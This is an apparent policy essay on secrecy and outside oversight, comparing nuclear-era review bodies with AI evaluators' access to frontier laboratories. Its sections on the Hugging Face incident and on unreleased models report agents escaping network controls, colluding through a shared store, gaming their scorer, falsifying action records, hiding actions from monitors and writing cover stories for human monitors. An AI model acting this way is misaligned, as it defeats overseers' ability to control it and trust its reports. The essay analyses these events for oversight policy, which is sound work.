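A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Defense Department, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. For vital information, it advised against counting on more than one year. The task force, which was led by the physicist Frederick Seitz and included Edward Teller, recommended opening almost all basic research and limiting most technical secrets to one to five years. It thought this could reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent.

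The task force argued that secrecy slowed American researchers at least as much as it slowed the Soviet Union. America's lead in microwave electronics and computers had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and laboratories doing highly classified work were having trouble recruiting the best scientists. But the task force had no systematic data on how long secrets lasted. It noted that neither Britain nor China had been "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons, but Britain tested its first about five years after the United States, and China about fifteen. France had able physicists but needed eight years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 1968, so some of the design ideas were evidently hard to rediscover.

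Even this task force wanted to protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. Such information can save another country's weapon designers a lot of time, while few civilian researchers have any use for it, so secrecy has few drawbacks and may prevent enormous harm. Galison also credits the physicists' silence about graphite with leading German scientists to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. German physicists had tested impure graphite and got misleading results, so the silence probably kept them from discovering their mistake.

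The task force believed that secrecy worked best against friendly countries and incompetent enemies, and it considered neither a serious threat. This is the weakest part of its argument when applied to nuclear weapons today, since a terrorist group or a poor country may be harmless mainly because it lacks knowledge that a stronger state could easily obtain. Quist recounts that Seitz himself had warned in the 1950s, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, that a country would struggle to stay ahead if its rival learned everything it knew and shared nothing in return.

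### Do companies keep too many secrets?

A company's staff have much the same incentives as the radar technician. An engineer may lose her job for telling an outsider too much, but she risks nothing by refusing to share a harmless result. The company has more reason than a government agency to correct this, because it pays for duplicated experiments and delayed products. It may also have to pay higher salaries to scientists who can't publish. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each young biologist received and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer less money.

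Trade-secret protection can also encourage research by making its results harder to steal. In a 2017 study, the economist Ivan Png compared companies' research spending as American states adopted a uniform trade-secret law at different times. He found that stronger protection was associated with higher spending, mainly among large companies and in high-technology industries.

A stricter rule seems to have had the opposite effect. Courts in some states let employers block workers from joining a competitor where they would inevitably use trade secrets. In 2018 Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared changes in patenting in those states with changes elsewhere and found that inventors covered by the rule produced fewer and less influential patents. One likely reason is that people who could not easily change jobs had less to gain from impressing other employers. Companies may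 also have kept more inventions secret instead of patenting them, so the fall in patents probably overstates the fall in invention. The decline is consistent with Gross's finding that wartime secrecy orders reduced later work by other inventors.

These studies do not measure the harm done when a company keeps a safety problem secret. Suppose an AI company discovers that a common method of training models to refuse dangerous requests fails when users write in a particular code. It can fix its own model and say nothing to rivals that use the same method. Publishing the flaw immediately would help attackers. The company could warn its rivals in confidence, but it has little commercial reason to, because it would not have to pay for damage done with their models.

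### Deliberation, trust and algorithmic secrets

Secrecy can also distort decisions about whether to build a dangerous technology and how to control it. According to Hatz, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2021 study of early nuclear diplomacy that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust needed for cooperation.

Secrecy also limited deliberation about the atomic bomb. President Truman learned the details of the project only after taking office in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. Relying partly on secret estimates of uranium supplies that few people could check, General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four.

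The evidence that secrecy damages trust is weaker. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz lists excessive secrecy among the causes, along with Cold War tensions, fears about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin also wanted his own bomb, and his spies had already told him much of what the Americans were hiding, so greater openness might not have saved the plan.

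The strongest reason to guard algorithmic secrets is that they can substitute for chips. If a new training method cuts costs by a third, a rival that learns it can do as much training as if it had bought 50 percent more chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him, that a few such leaks could cancel out the effect of export controls. A company that stays ahead may also have more time to test a dangerous model before releasing it. Ord concludes that key ideas would leak anyway, which suggests that this extra time would be short, but even a few months could be useful.

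AI companies could follow the Defense Science Board's approach by keeping the details of their training methods secret while sharing what they learn about dangers. This is harder when the method itself creates the danger. Outsiders needed to know something about how OpenAI's Astra reasoned to judge whether it was harder to monitor than earlier models, but OpenAI treated disclosure of that information as a leak.

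## Outside reviewers with clearances and with NDAs

Outsiders can examine secret work without making it public if they promise to keep it secret. Reviewers of government programs usually hold clearances, and reviewers of companies sign NDAs. Some cleared reviewers also have a legal right to see what they ask for, whereas organisations that examine AI companies do so at the company's invitation.

### Congress and its auditors

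Voters choose members of Congress and party leaders assign them to committees, so the agencies have no say in who oversees them. Members' office entitles them to receive secrets without a background investigation, but their staff need clearances. The law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Committees can also subpoena documents.

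Publishing what they learn is harder. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the intelligence committee may vote to release a secret, and if the President objects within five days, the full Senate decides. In practice the committee negotiates over what it can release. In 2009 it began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff read more than six million pages on computers supplied by the CIA, in a building the agency controlled. CIA employees later searched those computers to learn how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review, and the agency's director apologised. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument over redactions. The full report of more than 6,700 pages is still classified.

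The Government Accountability Office does much of Congress's detailed checking. The President appoints its head for 15 years with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders suggest candidates. Its cleared auditors can demand an agency's records, and the office can sue if the agency refuses, except over foreign intelligence records. Intelligence agencies long gave its auditors little access. When a report contains classified information, the office gives Congress the full version and publishes a shorter one after the agency identifies what is classified. The office can only recommend changes, but by its own count agencies adopt most of its recommendations within four years.

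### The JASON scientists and the Safety Board

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the government on secret technical problems since 1960. They hold clearances, work together for several weeks each summer and choose their own new members. But an agency commissions and pays for each study, and it decides what the members see and whether to release the result.

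In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and concluded that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least 100 years. The government had earlier estimated 45 to 60 years. The Energy Department released an unclassified summary, and the finding weakened the case for a large new factory to replace the cores.

JASON has lost sponsors because of its independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to add three members of its own choosing. JASON refused, DARPA stopped funding it, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. The Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency became the sponsor.

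Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as a standing body to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants and laboratories, where the department had largely policed itself. The President nominates its five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board can subpoena documents, hold hearings and station inspectors at the sites. It investigated Walter Tamosaitis's complaint at Hanford.

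The board publishes its recommendations without the classified details, and the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. It cannot close a plant or fine a contractor.

### Order 140.1

Even this board lost some of its access in May 2018, when the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with it. The order defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which excluded workers inside it. It also exempted many less hazardous facilities, let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and required contractors to go through the department before answering the board.

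The department said it was updating rules from 2001 and that its experts needed to speak frankly before reaching a decision. The board answered that the Atomic Energy Act already entitled it to "ready access" to whatever it considered necessary. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, officials stopped the board's staff from sitting in while experts deliberated about the safety of that work. The argument about frankness has some merit, but the staff had clearances and had observed such meetings for years.

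The board held public hearings and took its complaint to Congress. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to require "prompt and unfettered access" and to clarify that the board's work covered employees and contractors at the sites. The department may now turn away only people who lack a clearance or a need to know. The department revised the order in 2020 and signed an agreement with the board in 2022. The board's legal right did not prevent the restrictions, and Congress took 19 months to override them. But the board had a statute to rely on and could ask Congress to strengthen it.

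### Evaluators under NDAs

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might escape control, has no such statute. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR disclosed at the top of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it (METR, 2026).

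METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. These commitments make it less dependent on any company's money, but it still needs the companies' permission to do its work.

A reviewer may also endorse or criticise a claim whose evidence readers cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how its staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

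The UK AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, is part of the British government and publicly funded, so it has no commercial reason to please AI companies. But it too depends on agreements with them, because Parliament has not given it the power to demand unreleased models.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit known software weaknesses. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

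OpenAI agreed to an investigation by three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. People inside OpenAI disagreed about its scope. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep intellectual property from the outsiders, according to Hindustan Times, while Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, worried that METR would see too little.

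OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI itself asked for one of the questions, whether the design of the test had contributed. The outsiders spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

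*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone turned a shared software store into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal answers. Some agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and the researchers found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

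The agreement left out some of the most important questions: how training had produced this behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate, and how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The researchers could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved and searching the training data.

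The researchers also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. Greenblatt later wrote that such analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The main findings are still fairly credible, because the researchers had well over 90 percent of the messages from the period and could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them. Their figures for subtler behaviour, such as faking records, are less certain.

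OpenAI had the right to redact anything not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also admitted that they had tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected their drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. Their candour is useful, but they were in a difficult position because future investigations depended on companies' invitations. Federal investigators don't need an airline's invitation to examine a plane crash.

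### Working inside the company

During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI was also trying a closer arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex programming agents to bypass security limits and use all of a user's permissions.

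OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

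Anthropic offered better terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and promised that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing the redacted information.

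Other reviewers get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned an intermediate level, at which reviewers would see more and could publish without approval but would not have employee-like access.

Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures (the models' basic designs). Anthropic thinks architectures are especially likely to leak. METR is a potential target for thieves. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

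The exclusion could still hide a serious risk. If Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder to follow, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, METR might notice the effects in tests but could not inspect the cause. As a compromise, Anthropic could show the architecture to one or two METR employees on a company computer. They could then publish their opinion of whether it made the model harder to monitor, without describing how it worked.

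In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-like access. The agreements it announced on November 16 are much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and lists protocols for scoping the work, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has sent a team of six for four months, as it explained in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
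- METR will examine the largest training run of one kind, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, but may not publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

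Apollo may publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. thezvi, who reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

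Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

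The rule on conversations is the more damaging of the two restrictions. An employee who knows of a hidden problem may not be on the approved list, and will hesitate to approach an assessor who has to tell the company. Three colleagues were dismissed after contacts with outside researchers, which must have made such employees more cautious.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of directors receive the auditor's reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary and that the accord says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over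 time".

The accord gives no reviewer a right of access. A company that shut out its auditor would break a promise to the President without breaking the law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, so the accord may still have encouraged some access.

Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits by law, and California passed laws in October to validate AI auditors. A company that must undergo an audit has to let in some reviewer, but not necessarily METR or any other particular one. If the company hires the auditor, the auditor sees only what their contract allows, unless the statute also lets the auditor demand records and report refusals to the state. An auditor chosen by the company may also be reluctant to dispute what the company withholds, as Hattingh warned.

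Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they examine pay them. But they have some leverage, because a public company needs their signed opinion on its accounts. A safety auditor would have similar leverage if a company needed the auditor's opinion before releasing a model or using it internally.

### Which reviewers can do more?

| Reviewer | Right of entry | Independence | Expertise | Freedom to publish | Power to compel change |
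|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes, though agencies resist | Elected | Mostly from staff | Can vote to release secrets, but usually negotiate | Budgets and new laws |
| Government Accountability Office | Yes, except for much intelligence work | Head serves 15 years | Auditors and technical staff | Unclassified version | Recommendations |
| JASON | No | Chooses its members, but needs sponsors | Leading scientists | Sponsor decides | None |
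| Safety Board | Yes | President nominates, Senate confirms | Nuclear safety experts | Everything unclassified | Secretary must answer publicly |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement | Takes no fee, but needs the company's consent | AI evaluators | No veto; limited redactions | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | By agreement | OpenAI approves scope and contacts | AI evaluators | Redactions it can explain | None |

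A clearance alone gives a reviewer little power. JASON's members hold clearances, but an agency can keep them out by not commissioning a study. In that respect they are closer to METR than to the Safety Board, whose right of entry comes from Congress. If Anthropic cancelled METR's access, METR could tell the public but would have no legal right to get it back.

METR's staff are professionals at judging whether a model is hiding its reasoning, which few members of Congress could do. But the AI evaluators get much less time than the Safety Board's inspectors, who can watch a plant for years. The Hugging Face researchers had six days, and Transluce has six weeks.

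METR's agreement with Anthropic also gives it more freedom to publish than JASON has, since a JASON sponsor can withhold an entire report. Unlike a cleared reviewer who leaks classified information, an evaluator who breaks an NDA does not risk prison. But the evaluator may still avoid making a justified criticism to keep a working relationship with the company.

None of these reviewers can order a dangerous project to stop. Congress comes closest because it can refuse to fund a weapons program, but it does not fund the frontier laboratories. The Safety Board can make the Energy Secretary explain publicly why a recommendation was rejected, while OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore recommendations without giving a reason. A court can compel more disclosure than any of the evaluators can. In the week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta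 called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case survives OpenAI's objections, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath without OpenAI's approval.

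## Secrecy measures adopted by frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories limit what both their staff and outside reviewers can see. They choose most of these measures themselves and can drop them. Some resemble the rules of a weapons program, but the laboratories also try to keep the open culture of university research, which helps them attract scientists.

### Tents, fingerprints and isolated computers

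OpenAI divides its work into internal compartments, a practice it calls "information tenting". Employees may work on a project, or discuss it with those who do, only if the company has given them access. OpenAI used the system while developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the Financial Times described tenting in July 2025, relying on unnamed people close to the company.

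The newspaper's sources also described fingerprint scans at the doors of sensitive laboratories. Some of OpenAI's systems are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Others cannot connect to the internet without approval, so a thief who broke into one would struggle to send model weights out. OpenAI also vetted its staff more thoroughly and tightened access to its data centres. It told the newspaper that no particular incident had prompted the changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

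Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Two people must authorize access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, as RAND had recommended. The company did not claim that the controls would stop the most capable states.

Since the attack on Hugging Face, the laboratories have also had to guard against their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models on computers cut off from the live internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. It also monitors models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

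Blocking a connection can stop a model from escaping or an employee from stealing it. Need-to-know rules can make work less safe, as they did at Oak Ridge. At a laboratory, they can do so by hiding a dangerous training method from colleagues who might notice the problem.

### What OpenAI's staff could still read

A Reuters investigation of November 2026 suggests that OpenAI's "tents", which were meant to restrict access to sensitive projects, often failed to do so. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so engineers could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The density of the code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Employees often modified the closed environments in which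 they tested models, and did not always check the changes for security flaws.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not hold critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI restricted access to its most important projects and left the rest open, or if some of the complaints concern earlier years. No independent reviewer has published an assessment of either account.

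AI assistants that search a whole company's files can also defeat need-to-know rules, unless they show each user only what that user is already allowed to see. According to a court filing described by NDTV, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

On November 2, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a new round of security testing with Cathedral, the firm that had claimed days earlier to have broken into Anthropic's systems.

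### From GPT-3 to closed model reports

OpenAI disclosed in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that the model had 175 billion weights, arranged in 96 layers. It also reported the sources of the training text, the proportion drawn from each, and the amount of computation used, about 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI did not release the weights, but a well-funded rival could use the paper as a guide to building a similar model.

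OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

By 2025, frontier laboratories commonly withheld technical details about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI and two other companies no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other resources they had used.

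The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose the computing power used in a model's final training run. Two researchers answer each question independently and settle any disagreements. The company can then respond, and in 2025 these responses raised scores by nearly 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
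|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by 7 companies; researchers compiled the other 6 |

The averages are a poor measure of the trend. Only nine questions stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and many of the others became stricter. The companies also changed from year to year. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies submit reports containing previously unpublished information, and fewer companies were willing to submit them the next year. Every question also counts equally, so a company gains as much by naming its cloud provider as by revealing how much computing it used.

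Companies that stop disclosing information they previously published provide better evidence of growing secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that disclosed its training computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It was still among the three most open companies. IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose by publishing.

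The 2025 index covers models current in May of that year. It was still the newest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

### What the companies still publish

The laboratories disclose more about how their models behave than about how they build them. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities, dangers and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that the companies often described their tests in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

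A system card can also become outdated when a company changes a model after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose such changes. They averaged 44 percent of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 62 percent.

Companies publish some incident reports too. OpenAI's *Security* page lists its accounts of the Hugging Face attack and of a campaign to distil its models. But when a hacker broke into its internal messaging system in 2023, OpenAI told employees that April and did not tell the public or the FBI. Fortune (2024) reported this more than a year later. The Hugging Face attack had an outside victim, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to keep secret.

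In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The figures appeared in an essay calling for industry-wide limits, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). A company that wants its rivals to accept a limit has a reason to disclose how close it is to that limit.

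Selling shares also forces some disclosure. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its flotation, according to *Frontier AI employees alarmed* in Tom's Hardware. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this warning carries more legal weight than one in a blog post.

### Developers who give their weights away

Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, so they have no finished weights to protect from theft, but they may still hide how they made the models. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases came with the full description of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

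A public consortium in Switzerland has published the weights, data and training code of its model, Apertus, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The larger version earned 38 of 42 points for documentation in *MÖVE* (2026), the most of 39 models tested. Apertus shows that a capable model can be built without secrecy, although it is well behind the frontier.

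Mozilla reported that the best open models scored 54 in spring 2026, while the best closed model scored 60. If the gap is really that small, secrecy is doing little to delay the leading companies' competitors. But such comparisons exclude models that companies have not released.

### Models used only inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

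Some staff expected to find a technical solution, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use and selling only products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

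With so many sources, the worry is almost certainly widespread. But Mills does not say how many people held each view or how the companies ran the tests, so readers cannot judge how dangerous the models are. The public has seen some of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face attack.

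That attack supports Anthropic's point, since a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Fewer outsiders also look for faults in a model while it is used only internally. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of internal use, but the public does not see them. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Those employees would still have to consider their confidentiality agreements.

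### The case for military-grade security

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, is the best-known case for much stricter security. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the laboratories' most important secrets but only dozens needed the details of any one method, so companies could vet and monitor those few closely. He pointed out that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

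Aschenbrenner thought such measures might defeat ordinary industrial spies, but not a powerful state that made AI its first priority. He argued that to stop such a state, the companies needed the government, which can investigate staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. He wanted isolated data centres even for models that serve customers, and researchers working in secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use.

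He expected companies to object that this would slow them down. He replied that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown may lose to a rival that doesn't, but the country gains if every company accepts it, because moving at 90 percent speed is better than moving at full speed and losing the lead to spies.

This comparison assumes that everything leaks now and that nothing would leak afterwards. More generally, suppose a share p of a company's advances leaks today, stricter security would cut that to q, and the slowdown is s. Security then increases the number of advances that rivals lack if

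(1 − s)(1 − q) > 1 − p

If secrecy measures slow a laboratory's research by 10 percent, cutting the share that leaks from a half to a quarter is worthwhile, because the output that stays secret rises from 0.5 to 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75) of what the laboratory would otherwise produce. Cutting leaks from 10 percent to 5 percent is not worthwhile, because that output falls from 0.9 to 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95). Nobody has measured these shares. The security weaknesses at OpenAI suggest that spies could have taken a lot, but they are not evidence that spies did so.

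Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed three tiers of regulation for AI models. The least dangerous models would face almost no rules. Developers in the middle tier would have to publish information and test for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and for new algorithms and architectures. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff for security clearance, and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A model's tier would depend on abilities such as strategic planning and acting without supervision.

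Arnold has written at length about the harm government secrecy does, but he thinks transparency cannot stop spies. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could disable a data centre.

Some evidence suggests that compartments slow research. One person told the Financial Times that after OpenAI introduced tenting, "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later gave people access to only what they needed. Clearances would hinder research more, because they normally require American citizenship and the laboratories employ many foreigners.

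The stronger objection is that state secrecy would reduce outside scrutiny. Even Arnold's middle tier would cover new architectures, including designs like the one reported for OpenAI's Astra. A researcher who discussed one with an outside evaluator might then face prosecution as well as dismissal. Reviewers with security clearances could provide some of the lost scrutiny, but only if Congress gave them a right of entry like the one it gave the nuclear Safety Board.

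### Which measures have the force of law

Classified programs use nearly all the same measures, but with more legal force behind them.

| Laboratory measure | Counterpart in classified programs | What enforces the counterpart | What enforces the laboratory's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Need to know; special access programs | Executive order; loss of clearance | Employment contract; dismissal |
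| Fingerprint scans and guarded data centres | Approved secure rooms and buildings | Binding standards and inspections | Company policy |
| Isolated systems and blocked connections | Separate classified networks | Binding standards; contractors can lose their facility clearance | Company policy |
| Two-person access to weights | Two-person rule for nuclear weapons | Military and Energy Department rules | Company policy |
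| Staff screening | Background investigation | No access without a clearance | Employer's choice, within employment law |
| Staff monitoring | Continuous vetting; insider-threat programs | Condition of keeping a clearance | Employment contract, within privacy law |
| Unpublished methods | Classification; prepublication review | Prison for some disclosures; loss of earnings | NDA and trade-secret law; prison for theft |
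| Unreleased models | Secret weapons programs | Duty to inform congressional committees | Risk summaries sent to California |

The laboratories' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, are partly binding. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, but adds that the EU AI Act requires frontier laboratories to have such a policy. California also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, and the Attorney General can seek penalties against developers that break their own rules. A company can still change a rule it finds too burdensome if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

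## Government secrecy that now reaches frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories chose most of their secrecy themselves, but in June 2026 the US government began to impose some too. President Trump ordered officials to build a classified test for powerful AI models, and ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

### A classified test for AI models

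On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches the threshold to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

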